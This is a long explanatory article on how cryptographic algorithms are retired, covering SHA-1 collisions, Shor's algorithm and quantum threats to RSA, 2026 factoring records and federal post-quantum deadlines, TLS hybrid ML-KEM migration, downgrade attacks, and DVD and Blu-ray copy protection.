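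In February 2017, CWI and Google announced two PDF files that had the same SHA-1 hash but different visible contents. Finding this collision took about 2^63 SHA-1 computations, equivalent to 6,500 years on one ordinary processor followed by 110 years on one graphics processor (GPU). The two files had to begin identically, so an attacker could not use the method directly to forge a certificate in somebody else's name.

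Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin removed that restriction in January 2020 with *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, which reported a chosen-prefix collision. The computation took two months on 900 graphics processors and cost about $75,000. They estimated that repeating it would cost $45,000 because prices had since fallen. To demonstrate the attack, they made two keys for the email encryption system PGP, in the names of two different people, so that a signature vouching for one was also valid for the other. Such an attack would no longer have worked on the web, because browsers had stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates three years earlier.

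NIST announced in December 2022 that it would retire SHA-1 completely by 31 December 2030, which is 25 years after Wang's attack. After that date, federal agencies will be unable to buy cryptographic products that still use it.

### Why Shor's algorithm breaks RSA

RSA dates from 1977, and its smaller keys have already been retired. Researchers factored a 512-bit challenge number in 1999 and a 768-bit one in 2009. NIST disallowed 1024-bit keys for new signatures after 2013, although nobody has publicly factored a key of that size. Larger keys have so far protected RSA against ordinary computers, but they would help little against a large quantum computer, which could factor them efficiently using an algorithm that Peter Shor discovered in 1994.

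Most of Shor's algorithm is school arithmetic. To factor 77 without knowing that it is 7 × 11:

1. Choose a number that shares no factor with 77, such as 20. Keep multiplying by 20, and after each step keep only the remainder after dividing by 77. This gives 20, 15, 69, 71, 34, 64, 48, 36, 27, 1, and then the same ten numbers again.
2. The length of the cycle, ten, is called the period. Ten multiplications by 20 lead back to 1.
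3. Look at the number halfway through the cycle, 34. Five multiplications lead to 34 and five more lead to 1, so 34 × 34 must also leave a remainder of 1.
4. Now 34 and 1 are two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder, just what the machine in Rabin's proof provided. Their difference is 33, which shares the factor 11 with 77. Their sum is 35, which shares the factor 7.

If the period is odd or the halfway number is 76, the method fails and must be repeated with another starting number. For a product of two primes, at least half of the possible starting numbers work.

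Only the period is hard to find. For a 2048-bit RSA key, it can be a number of about 600 digits, so no ordinary computer could list the whole cycle. A quantum computer can put its quantum bits, or qubits, into a combination of a vast number of exponents and compute the remainders for all of them in one pass. Reading the result then would give only one random remainder, which doesn't reveal the period. Shor's algorithm therefore applies the quantum Fourier transform before the reading, which makes the contributions of the different exponents reinforce one another at values related to the period and nearly cancel everywhere else. The reading gives one of those values, and an ordinary computer can usually work out the period from a few such readings.

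In the conference talk *Quantum Woof*, Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) say the work grows with the square of the number of bits. Going from a 1024-bit key to a 2048-bit key would then roughly quadruple it. With the best ordinary method, the same change multiplies the work by roughly 2^32, or four billion.

### How large a quantum computer it would take

Qubits make frequent errors, so a useful machine has to combine many noisy qubits into each reliable one. Estimates of how many noisy qubits are needed to break RSA-2048 have fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå calculated that 20 million could factor a 2048-bit number in eight hours. Jacobs reports in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected* that Gidney's 2025 estimate is under one million qubits and less than a week. Gidney saved qubits by doing some of the arithmetic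 approximately and by storing idle qubits more densely. Part of the tradeoff is a longer computation, since the smaller machine would have to run for about five days without interruption.

In February 2026 Iceberg Quantum published a design that it said would need fewer than 100,000 qubits to break RSA-2048. The design relies on more efficient error correction, which requires connections between qubits that are not immediate neighbours. Another company, Oratomic, gave a lower figure of about 10,000 qubits, but for P-256, an elliptic-curve system with much shorter keys. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* reports that Oratomic's machine would use neutral atoms and might need only three or four of them for each reliable qubit, compared with about a thousand physical qubits in some other designs. Google had meanwhile improved the quantum algorithm for attacking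 elliptic curves. It kept the details secret and published only a mathematical proof that it had such an algorithm.

None of these machines exists. IBM's Condor chip has 1,121 qubits, as Jacobs notes, and the number of qubits is only part of the problem. Gutmann and Neuhaus, who are sceptical of the whole enterprise, point out that an attempt to factor 35 with Shor's algorithm failed because the computation became too noisy. The estimates have fallen because people found better algorithms and error correction, so they don't measure progress in building the machine. They still matter to anyone planning a migration, because a smaller machine is easier to build.

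### What ordinary computers can do to RSA

The record for factoring an RSA number on ordinary computers stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026. A French and American team had set it with 2,700 core-years of work (one core-year is one processor core running for a year), according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). On 3 September, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 with the help of Claude. Weis prints the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026), so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. Some of these challenge numbers are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in bits, as Cook explains in *New RSA number factored*.

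Both men used the general number field sieve, the best factoring method known for ordinary computers. Like Shor's algorithm, it ends with two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder, but it must build them from billions of smaller relations. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that the computers collected 13.85 billion relations for RSA-260. Lu moved the heaviest work to graphics processors, and AI programming agents helped write and tune the code. He estimated the cost at $414,000.

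The records therefore came from better engineering rather than better mathematics. RSA-896 took about ten days and thousands of chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. An anonymous monitoring site, *Is RSA broken?* (2026), estimates the work at about 30 GPU-years and extrapolates that RSA-2048 would take 35 billion times as much. That is about a trillion GPU-years, or a million years on a million graphics processors. The formula leaves out practical matters such as memory, and the result is accurate only to an order of magnitude, but faster code alone could not close a gap this wide.

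An attack published in autumn 2026 is more interesting mathematically because it forges RSA signatures without factoring the public key. In Rabin's scheme, anyone who can perform the private-key operation without the private key can also factor the public key. Nobody has proved this for RSA, and researchers at the University of California San Diego and Inria in France exploited this difference.

The RSA attack requires temporary access to a service that will apply the private key to any number it receives. After a great many requests and a long computation, the attacker can forge signatures without further access. Researchers did this for a 1024-bit key in a few months using about 1,380 core-years, compared with at least 500,000 core-years to factor the key, according to Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing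 power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that the attack reduces the work required for 2048-bit keys from 2^112 operations to 2^90.

Few systems give attackers that kind of access. Ordinary signature schemes first pad the message's hash in a fixed or randomised format, so an outsider can't choose the exact number the key is applied to. Some hardware security modules do allow this, as does Privacy Pass, a protocol that lets people prove they are legitimate users without revealing their identity. An attack on Privacy Pass would take about 2^43 requests, and most operators change their keys regularly.

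In a November follow-up, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with the same two institutions, weakened the protection that padding provides. If the padding is fixed and the attacker controls at least about half of the signed block, forging a signature is no harder than without padding. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports this for 1024-bit keys and says that keys of 2048 bits and above are not under threat. Unusually, the retirement came well before the attack, as NIST had disallowed 1024-bit keys for new signatures more than twelve years earlier.

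### The rumour of November 2026

On the last weekend of November 2026, people on social media claimed that an American AI company had broken RSA-2048. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the speculation grew as an Anthropic engineer drew attention to the newly formed Cryptography Incident Review Group and an organiser of an MIT workshop changed a session's title from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". Elon Musk wrote that he had heard about a break from a few people, and Germany's cybersecurity agency began looking into the claim.

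No publication has confirmed the rumour. The results Anthropic released on 30 November were the lattice papers, and a US government source described the work as theoretical, according to Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*. Anyone could confirm a published break by multiplying the two prime factors of a 2048-bit challenge number, as they can for RSA-896, but nobody has published such a pair. A secret break remains possible, but outsiders have no evidence of one to examine.

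### The rules now in force

NIST published its final plan for replacing RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (IR 8547), on 27 October 2026. A draft by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) was open for comment until January 2025. NIST will deprecate these algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Between those dates, data owners must assess the risk and decide whether to keep using them, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*. Symmetric ciphers with at least 128 bits of security, such as AES, can remain in use.

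The most sensitive federal systems have less time. Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed in June 2026, and a memorandum from the White House budget office, M-26-15, set two earlier deadlines for them:

- 31 December 2030 for agreeing on secret keys by quantum-resistant methods
- 31 December 2031 for quantum-resistant digital signatures

Key agreement comes first because an eavesdropper can record traffic today and decrypt it once a quantum computer exists, whereas a forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the forgery. As MeriTalk reports, the 2035 goal for completing the federal transition remains, and the order's earlier dates apply to priority systems. Some news reports said incorrectly that the order had moved the deadline for the whole government from 2035 to 2030.

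US federal agencies are not well prepared to replace their vulnerable cryptography. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, checked whether 24 large agencies had listed their vulnerable cryptography, worked out what replacing it would cost, and tested the new algorithms. MeriTalk reports that none had fully done all three. Private companies don't have to meet the federal deadlines, though those that sell to the government have a strong reason to. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and to finish replacing their cryptography by 2035.

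The NSA oversees military and intelligence systems and issued an advisory for them on 2 December 2026. New equipment for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, under rules that predate the advisory. The NSA also wants operators to list the cryptography they depend on and to isolate and monitor anything they can't fix immediately. It is especially worried about the signatures that devices use to check their built-in software. Those algorithms may be hard to change during a device's lifetime, so a poor choice at purchase could mean replacing the hardware later, according to The Block.

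CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports two statements that the NSA issued on the same day. One called the AI companies' discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat". The other, issued jointly with two other agencies, denied that there was an immediate and widespread threat. The statements are compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate or widespread. The first was for people who run military systems, who have to protect some secrets and equipment for decades, while the joint statement was for a public that had spent the weekend hearing that RSA was broken.

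The investor Nic Carter offered a less mild reading, The Block reports, suggesting that a laboratory might have found a faster way to factor on ordinary computers or that the lattice results had alarmed the NSA. The second explanation fits poorly with the NSA's advice, because the algorithms it tells operators to adopt include lattice schemes. The first is consistent with that advice, but there is no public evidence for it. Nicholas DiCola of the security company Zero Networks gave Infosecurity Magazine a simpler explanation. He thinks the rumour about RSA-2048 prompted the advisory, and that the NSA wanted people to prepare before such a break could happen.

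### The three timelines compared

| | MD5 | SHA-1 | RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First serious warning | 1996, Dobbertin | 2005, Wang, Yin and Yu | 1994, Shor |
| First public collision or break | 2004 | 2017 | None |
| First demonstrated forgery of an identity | 2008 | 2020 | None |
| Removal | 2012 in Firefox, but still in RADIUS in 2024 | Early 2017 in browsers; 31 December 2030 under NIST's rules | Disallowed by NIST after 2035 |
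| Warning to first break | 8 years | 12 years | More than 32 years so far |
| Warning to removal | 16 years in Firefox, more than 28 in RADIUS | 12 years in browsers, 25 under NIST's rules | 41 years |

RSA's retirement is less leisurely than its 41 years make it look, because for most of that time there was no standardised replacement. NIST finished the first post-quantum standards only in August 2024. According to MeriTalk, NIST has observed that past transitions took 10 to 20 years from the new standard to its full integration into information systems. The web's move away from SHA-1 fits that range, since NIST standardised the replacement, SHA-2, in 2002 and browsers finished the change 15 years later. Counting the same way from August 2024 gives 2034 to 2044, so federal agencies will have to move about as fast as anyone has before to meet the 2035 deadline.

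## How a system changes its algorithm, and what that costs

An engineer who replaces an algorithm has to change every program that uses it, and those programs must keep communicating during the change. If a website switched to a new algorithm overnight, visitors with older browsers could no longer connect. Housley (2015), in *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms*, tells designers to assume that any algorithm will eventually become obsolete and to build in a way of replacing it from the start. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the standards for internet protocols, published his guidelines as RFC 7696, a best current practice. Housley also co-wrote the NIST white paper on agility, and the two documents describe much the same mechanisms.

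### The parts that make replacement possible

The simplest part is labeling. The protocol's designers give each algorithm a number, and each connection or message carries the number of the algorithm it uses. Without these labels, designers have to publish a new version of the whole protocol to change one algorithm. Some protocols number each algorithm separately, while others number whole combinations, called cipher suites. Suites guarantee that the parts fit together, but they require many more numbers. Four ciphers, three hash functions and five ways of agreeing on a key make 60 suites. A public registry lists the numbers. According to Housley, nobody should change or delete an entry, but the registry should be able to mark it as deprecated.

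Labels let two programs negotiate which algorithm to use. One sends a list of the algorithms it supports, and the other picks the best one that both have. A standard usually names an algorithm that every program must support, so that any two programs have at least one in common. The IETF changes these mandatory algorithms gradually. Barker and colleagues give the example of S/MIME, a standard for encrypted email, which added AES in 2004 and made it mandatory in 2010.

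A program's agility depends on how its code calls the cryptography. If an email program names AES in 200 places, someone has to find and change all 200 to replace it. Barker and colleagues recommend a software interface that hides the algorithm. The program asks a library to encrypt something, and the administrator's policy determines which algorithms the library may use. The policy can also treat old and new data differently, for instance by blocking new encryption with Triple DES, a stopgap successor to the Data Encryption Standard, while still letting users decrypt their old files. If a system is too old for anyone to edit safely, its owners can put a gateway in front of it that wraps its traffic in modern encryption.

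An organisation also needs an inventory of its cryptography, because it can't replace what it doesn't know it has. Barker and colleagues suggest starting with the most valuable data, finding the code, devices and protocols that protect it, and ranking them by risk. The organisation then replaces what it can, shields the rest, and repeats the process.

Certificates help systems change algorithms because they expire. A key works with only one algorithm, so the owner has a chance to switch algorithms when the key's certificate expires. An authority can also revoke a certificate early so that browsers stop trusting the key. The authorities' own certificates are the exception, because people often expect them to last for decades. If a browser maker drops the algorithm used by one of these certificates, every certificate that depends on that certificate also stops working.

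Finally, the new code has to reach the device. The manufacturer signs each update, and the device checks the signature before installing it. This stops attackers from posing as the manufacturer unless they can forge its signature, as the makers of Flame did with a Microsoft certificate. The signature algorithm also weakens over time, so the manufacturer has to send out a replacement while signatures made with the old one are still trustworthy.

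### A web connection moves to ML-KEM

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts web pages. In its current version, TLS 1.3, a browser and a server have usually agreed on a key with X25519, an elliptic-curve method. Each side picks a secret number and sends the other a value computed from it. Each then combines its own secret number with the value it received, and both get the same 32-byte result. An eavesdropper sees only the two exchanged values and would need a large quantum computer to work out the result from them.

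With ML-KEM, the browser makes a fresh pair of keys and sends the public one. The server uses it to encrypt a random secret, and the browser decrypts the result. Browser makers chose a hybrid of ML-KEM and X25519 because cryptographers had studied the lattices behind ML-KEM for much less time than the elliptic curves behind X25519. The hybrid runs both methods and combines the results. Stebila, Fluhrer and Gueron explain in *Hybrid Key Exchange in TLS 1.3* that the key then stays secret as long as at least one of the two methods remains unbroken.

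The most widely used hybrid is X25519MLKEM768, which Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, in *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, define in detail. A connection that uses it begins like this:

1. The browser sends a list of the methods it supports. The hybrid is number 4588 and plain X25519 is number 29. To save time, the browser includes its half of the exchange for both. The hybrid half takes 1,216 bytes, of which 1,184 are the ML-KEM public key, and the plain half takes 32.
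2. A server that knows the hybrid picks 4588 and replies with 1,120 bytes, which contain the encrypted ML-KEM secret and its own X25519 value. An older server doesn't recognise 4588, so it ignores it and picks 29.
3. If they are using the hybrid, both sides now have two secrets of 32 bytes each. They join them into one string of 64 bytes and derive the encryption keys from it, just as they would have done from the single X25519 secret.
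4. The server signs a hash of the whole conversation so far, including the browser's list. If someone on the network has deleted 4588 from the list, the browser's record of the conversation no longer matches the server's, and the browser breaks off.

Someone who has broken ML-KEM knows half of the 64 bytes but still has to guess the other 32, which have 2^256 possible values. This protection holds only if the two halves are independent. Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn that if both methods use the same faulty random number generator, a leak from one can expose the other.

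The change took several years. In October 2022, Cloudflare turned on a trial version, based on Kyber, for the sites it serves, when hardly any browsers could use it. Chrome enabled it by default on desktop computers in April 2024, and some connections failed because equipment on the other end couldn't handle a first message from the browser that was larger than one network packet. When NIST published the final ML-KEM in August 2024, it was incompatible with the trial version and needed a new number. Browsers added the final hybrid within months, starting with Firefox 132 and Chrome 131, the versions listed in Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide*.

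Website operators got the hybrid mostly by upgrading their software. In 2025 the libraries OpenSSL, GnuTLS and Go all began to enable it by default, according to Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026). The IETF didn't publish the formal standard until 10 August 2026, almost two years after the browsers had started using the hybrid.

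The trial version has already reached the end of this process. The registry now marks its numbers "D" for discouraged, a category the IETF (2025) had created the previous December. X25519 on its own is far from that stage. NIST's rules will disallow it for federal agencies after 2035, but no major browser has announced a date for refusing it on the public web. When such a date comes, a server that receives a list without the hybrid will close the connection in step 2 instead of picking number 29.

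### How much traffic has moved

At the start of 2024, less than 3% of requests reaching Cloudflare used post-quantum key agreement. Cloudflare reports that more than 60% did by February 2026. Among human traffic, the share rose from 29% at the beginning of 2025 to more than half by the end of the year, according to InfoQ (2025). heise online's *Cloudflare Report* attributes the rapid growth to browser updates.

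TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives a more recent figure of 57.3% for July to September 2026, up from 32% a year earlier. This figure includes bots, so it doesn't mean that adoption has fallen since February.

These figures reflect browser support more than website support, because every connection counted ends at one of Cloudflare's own servers, all of which support the hybrid. Cloudflare often has to fetch the page from the customer's server over a second connection. In February 2026, only about 10% of the customer servers it scanned supported the hybrid, although that was ten times the share at the start of 2025. If Cloudflare had refused plain X25519 that month, it would have turned away nearly 40% of requests and could have reached only about one in ten of the customer servers it scanned.

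### Downgrade attacks

Negotiation lets old and new programs communicate, but it also makes downgrade attacks possible. In these attacks, someone on the network tampers with the negotiation so that both programs use the weakest option they share, even though both support a better one.

Two attacks of this kind became public in 2015. Both exploited deliberately weak "export" suites, which used 512-bit keys. Designers had added these suites to the protocol that became TLS because American export rules in the 1990s limited the strength of encryption in software sold abroad. The government relaxed the rules around 2000, but many servers still supported the suites fifteen years later.

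In the FREAK attack, announced in March 2015, the attacker changed the browser's request to one for export-grade RSA, and the server replied with a 512-bit key. The browser should have rejected the key because it had not requested export-grade RSA, but a bug in several widely used programs, including Apple's, caused browsers to accept it. Factoring a 512-bit key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept using the same weak key until someone restarted them, so an attacker who factored it once could intercept connections until then.

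Logjam, announced in May, targeted Diffie-Hellman and didn't need a bug of that sort. Diffie-Hellman is an older relative of X25519, and its strength depends on the size of a prime number that the server chooses. Barker and colleagues note that the suites in TLS 1.2 specify Diffie-Hellman without specifying a size. A browser that asked for the ordinary version therefore got a 512-bit reply in the format it expected, and accepted it. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues describe the attack in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). They found that 82% of vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of computation on that prime, they could break an individual connection in about a minute.

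TLS 1.2 did check for tampering. At the end of the negotiation, each side sent a code computed from the whole conversation and the new key. But an attacker who had broken the weak key exchange knew the key and could forge the code. Housley warns about the general problem of protecting a negotiation with a weak algorithm. In TLS 1.3, the server's signature covers the browser's list, so the attacker would also have to forge that signature while the browser waits. Anyone who can do that can impersonate the server without a downgrade.

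### Why old options stay

The export suites lasted so long because removing an algorithm causes immediate trouble and keeping it usually doesn't. A server administrator who disables an old algorithm may cut off a customer that same day to prevent an attack that might never come. Housley writes that people dislike breaking connections even for the sake of security, so flawed algorithms survive far too long. The code for these algorithms also gets little use, so bugs in it can go unnoticed for years.

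Old options can even come back into use. In 2011 an attack called BEAST exploited the way TLS then used ciphers such as AES. Many sites responded by switching to RC4, an older cipher that the attack didn't affect. They could switch quickly, as agility is supposed to allow, because every browser still supported RC4. Two years later researchers showed how to recover parts of messages encrypted with RC4, and in 2015 the IETF prohibited it in TLS. Barker and colleagues credit an engineer, Andrei Popov, with leading the effort to remove it from browsers.

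Even a prompt replacement takes years. Housley reports that SHA-256, the main successor to SHA-1, took more than five years to go from protocol specifications to widespread use, although writing the specifications and the code was fairly quick. Most of the delay came from waiting for each product's next release, then for customers to install it, and then for administrators to change the settings. Some infrastructure providers wouldn't switch until every potential client could use the new algorithm.

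### The case for a single fixed suite

WireGuard, a program for encrypted tunnels between computers, doesn't negotiate algorithms. Its creator, Jason Donenfeld, chose one method for each job: X25519 for agreeing on keys, ChaCha20-Poly1305 for encryption and BLAKE2s for hashing. An attacker can't push two WireGuard users towards a weaker option because there isn't one, and no administrator can choose a bad setting. The original version had fewer than 4,000 lines of code, few enough for one person to review. If one of its algorithms breaks, the plan is for everybody to install a new version.

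Housley concedes that this makes a protocol simpler, but he thinks the simplicity sometimes misleads designers. His example is the first Wi-Fi standard, whose only encryption method was WEP. Its designers had tied many other details of the protocol to WEP, so replacing it after researchers broke it took a very large effort. This is a better argument against careless design than against WireGuard, whose users can at least replace the whole program, but it does show that a fixed suite needs a good plan for replacing it.

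A new version doesn't always remove the negotiation either. If some users upgrade before others, servers have to accept both versions for a while. Browsers used to handle this by retrying with an older version whenever a connection failed. In the POODLE attack of 2014, an attacker made connections fail until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, a protocol from 1996. The only sure ways to avoid this are for everyone to switch at once or for upgraded users to refuse the old version.

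A company that runs WireGuard on its own laptops and server can change the algorithm at both ends over a weekend. Nobody can do this for the web, because millions of people and organisations control the two ends. A fixed suite therefore seems better when one party controls both ends, but negotiation is hard to avoid otherwise.

In practice, the two designs have moved closer together. TLS 1.3 dropped the export suites and RC4, and its designers cut the list of cipher suites to five, from more than 300 in the registry for earlier versions. WireGuard lets users mix an extra secret into the key exchange. A separate program such as Rosenpass can generate that secret with post-quantum methods, so users get a hybrid key exchange without a new version of WireGuard.

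Both designs still require updates. Two programs can negotiate a new algorithm only if both already have it installed, and WireGuard users have to replace the program.

### Five conditions for any migration

The move to ML-KEM depended on five things, though neither NIST nor the IETF lists conditions that every migration must meet. Without any one of the five, the move would have stalled or would never be complete.

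1. Someone has authority to decide. No single body runs the web, so the decision was divided. NIST chose ML-KEM, the IETF defined the hybrid and assigned its number, browser makers turned it on, and server operators accepted it. Each could decide only for its own part, but between them they covered the whole connection.

2. A channel reaches the deployed copies. Browsers update themselves, usually without the user noticing. Many website operators have to upgrade a library by hand or wait for a supplier to do it, which helps explain why so few of the servers behind Cloudflare supported the hybrid in early 2026. Devices that cannot receive updates at all have no such channel.

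3. The holder wants the update, or at least doesn't resist it. The hybrid protects both the visitor and the website, and it costs them only a little extra data per connection. Hardly anyone has a reason to prevent a browser from installing it.

4. A better replacement exists. For key agreement, ML-KEM was good enough, and the hybrid meant that nobody had to give up X25519 to try it. Signatures are harder. An ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for an RSA signature of similar strength against ordinary computers, and a hybrid signature would need two public keys. The server's signature in step 4 of the connection is therefore usually still RSA or elliptic-curve.

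5. Relying parties can refuse the old version. Once enough browsers support the hybrid, a server can stop accepting plain X25519, and a browser can do the same to servers. Until they do, people with old software will go on making connections that an eavesdropper can record and decrypt later.

A migration can finish without everyone's cooperation if servers refuse connections that use the old algorithm. The owner of a ten-year-old phone may never update it, either because the manufacturer has stopped sending updates or because the owner doesn't care. A bank can still complete its own migration by refusing the phone's connections, since the phone needs the bank's server to do anything useful with the account. Nobody can block an old algorithm this way if people can use it alone, on data they already have.

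## What cryptography cannot take back

Cryptographic agility protects what a system sends in future, but it does much less for anything already outside the owner's control. For example, an eavesdropper who recorded an encrypted conversation in 2020 doesn't need the server operator's permission to decrypt it. Cryptographers have decades of experience with such cases.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

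Some attackers record encrypted data today so they can read it once the encryption algorithm is broken, a tactic that security agencies call "harvest now, decrypt later". Suppose the target is a web connection that uses only X25519 to agree on a key. The attacker saves the two values that the browser and server exchange at the start, along with all the ciphertext. Years later, the attacker uses a large quantum computer to work out the key from those two values and decrypts the recording.

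Browsers and servers normally pick new secret numbers for each connection, so the attacker has to repeat the quantum computation for each one. Older versions of TLS also let the browser encrypt its secret with the server's long-term RSA key. Anyone who breaks that key can read every recorded connection that used it this way.

The NSA and two other agencies warned in *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023) that attackers could target sensitive information now and decrypt it later. By December 2026 the NSA was saying that attackers already do this, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Outsiders can't easily check the claim, because someone who only listens leaves nothing for the victim to find.

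How much this matters depends on how long the data has to stay secret. The Waterloo mathematician Michele Mosca was an early advocate of planning around that question. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems meant to keep secrets for a long time should migrate even sooner than others. The usual way to work out how soon is an inequality that bears his name. It uses three lengths of time:

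- *x*, the number of years the data must stay secret
- *y*, the number of years the migration will take
- *z*, the number of years until somebody has a quantum computer that can break the old algorithm

If *x* + *y* > *z*, some of the data is exposed.

Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for ten years and needs eight years to migrate to a new algorithm, and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption arrives in nine years. A record sent with the old algorithm in year 8, just before the migration ends, should stay secret until year 18, but an attacker who saved it can read it from year 9. A record sent today is also exposed, but only for the last of its ten years.

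The excess of *x* + *y* over *z* is also the number of years of hospital traffic at risk. Here it is 10 + 8 − 9 = 9 years, from one year ago until the migration ends in year 8. Agility can shrink *y*. If the hospital could switch overnight, the exposed period would fall from nine years to one. The records it sent during the past year would still be exposed, because they must stay secret until after the quantum computer arrives. Encrypting the hospital's own archive again with a new algorithm would not protect the attacker's copy.

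Nobody knows *z*, and estimates of it have changed considerably. The hospital does know *x*, which can vary by type of data. A login code is useless after a few minutes, whereas a patient's genetic data may be sensitive for a lifetime. NIST therefore wants to prioritize systems that protect long-lived secrets, as Help Net Security reports.

### Why signatures are different

Once an attacker can read an old message, the damage is done. A forged signature, however, causes harm only if somebody accepts it, so a relying party can still prevent this by refusing signatures made with the old algorithm. If every browser rejects RSA certificates before a suitable quantum computer exists, it doesn't matter how many RSA certificates attackers have saved.

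The owner of a genuine signature can also replace it without changing the signed software. According to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, the NSA's December advisory tells organisations to set up post-quantum certificate authorities, reissue their certificates and re-sign their software and firmware with the new algorithms.

Signatures on documents that people keep for decades need extra protection. Suppose a bank and a customer sign a 30-year mortgage with RSA in 2026. In 2050, someone with a quantum computer might forge a different mortgage dated 2026, with RSA signatures that look as valid as the originals. To prevent this, the bank can have a timestamping service sign a hash of the original with a newer algorithm while RSA is still secure. A court can then ignore any RSA signature that lacks such a timestamp. The bank can repeat this whenever the newer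 algorithm starts to weaken.

These remedies work only if they are applied in time. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*, the NSA now warns of "trust now, exploit later" as well as "harvest now, decrypt later." Harvesting threatens secrets, while "trust now, exploit later" fits a system that keeps trusting an old signature key until an attacker can forge signatures with it. Most systems can be updated to reject the key, but some were built so that they can't be.

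### Signature checks built into hardware

When a phone or router starts, it first runs a program that the factory wrote permanently into the chip. This program checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of software before running it. That software checks the piece after it, and so on until the whole system is running. Every check depends on the permanent program and the public key it trusts, together called the hardware root of trust. The chip often stores a hash of that key in fuses that the factory can blow only once.

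If the chip's permanent program can verify only RSA signatures, no update can add another algorithm. The manufacturer could sign its software with ML-DSA, but the chip couldn't verify the signature. The chip is the relying party here, and it can't be changed to reject RSA, so an attacker with a quantum computer could forge an RSA signature and make the device start any software.

This explains the NSA's December 2026 warning about "costly hardware replacement", quoted in The Block. Stern (2026), in conference slides on the NSA's approved algorithms, advises making all new hardware at least upgradeable to full quantum resistance, and adds that this probably requires a quantum-resistant signature in the root of trust. The device also needs spare memory and processing power, since the new keys and signatures are larger.

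The NSA also approves two older kinds of signature for firmware, LMS and XMSS, whose security depends only on a hash function. They are awkward to use because each key can sign only a limited number of times and the signer must keep an exact count. But cryptographers understand hash functions well, which is worth some inconvenience if nobody can correct the choice later.

Agencies have few options for equipment they own but can't update. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) orders them to find systems that can support neither post-quantum nor hybrid cryptography, and to prioritize those systems for replacement or decommissioning. This is expensive, but it can work because the equipment's owner wants it to be secure and can disconnect it even when it can't be updated.

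Owners don't always want a flaw fixed. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the permanent start-up program of the Nintendo Switch, a games console. Anyone holding the console could use the flaw to run software that Nintendo had not signed. Nintendo could correct the chips in new consoles but not in the millions it had already sold. Many owners wanted the flaw because it let them run their own programs or pirated games.

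### DVDs and Blu-ray discs

Film studios faced this problem on a larger scale. They wanted customers to watch DVDs but not copy them, so every player had to be able to decrypt a film without revealing the key to its owner. From about 1996 they used the Content Scramble System (CSS), which works in three stages:

1. The disc contains the film, encrypted with a title key. It also contains the title key, encrypted with a disc key.
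2. The disc contains about 400 copies of the disc key, each encrypted with a different player key. Manufacturers receive player keys under licence and build them into their players.
3. The player uses its own key to decrypt one copy of the disc key, then uses the disc key to get the title key, and finally decrypts the film.

The DVD cipher's designers kept it secret and gave it 40-bit keys, short enough for a patient attacker to try them all. In October 1999 the Norwegian teenager Jon Lech Johansen and two people who remain anonymous released DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. They had a player key from a software player whose developers hadn't hidden it properly.

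In theory, the studios could have left that player's copy of the disc key off new discs. But once the cipher was public, Frank Stevenson soon found a way to recover a key from six known bytes of data in about 2^16 steps instead of 2^40. He then broke the method that protected the title keys, and other people used his results to work out many more player keys. Stevenson (1999) concluded in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* that the films would have been unprotected even if manufacturers had stored every key securely in hardware.

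The studios couldn't replace the cipher either, because every DVD player on sale had it built in and would have rejected discs that used another. The organisation that licensed CSS sued people who distributed DeCSS, and Norwegian prosecutors put Johansen on trial, but the court acquitted him. The VideoLAN project still maintains a free library for decrypting DVDs and released a new version in July 2026.

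For the next generation of discs, HD DVD and Blu-ray, the industry adopted the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). It uses AES with 128-bit keys, so nobody was likely to break the cipher. Its designers expected people to extract keys from players instead, and included a way to lock out any player whose keys had leaked.

In a simplified version, eight players are arranged as in a knockout tournament, and each holds four keys: its own, one it shares with its neighbour, one for its group of four, and one for all eight. An ordinary disc needs only one copy of its main key, encrypted for all eight players. If player 1's keys leak, new discs instead carry three copies: one for players 5 to 8, one for players 3 and 4, and one for player 2. Player 1 can't decrypt any of these, but the other seven work as before. The number of copies grows slowly with the number of players, so shutting out one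 player among a billion would take about 30. AACS uses a more efficient arrangement of the same kind.

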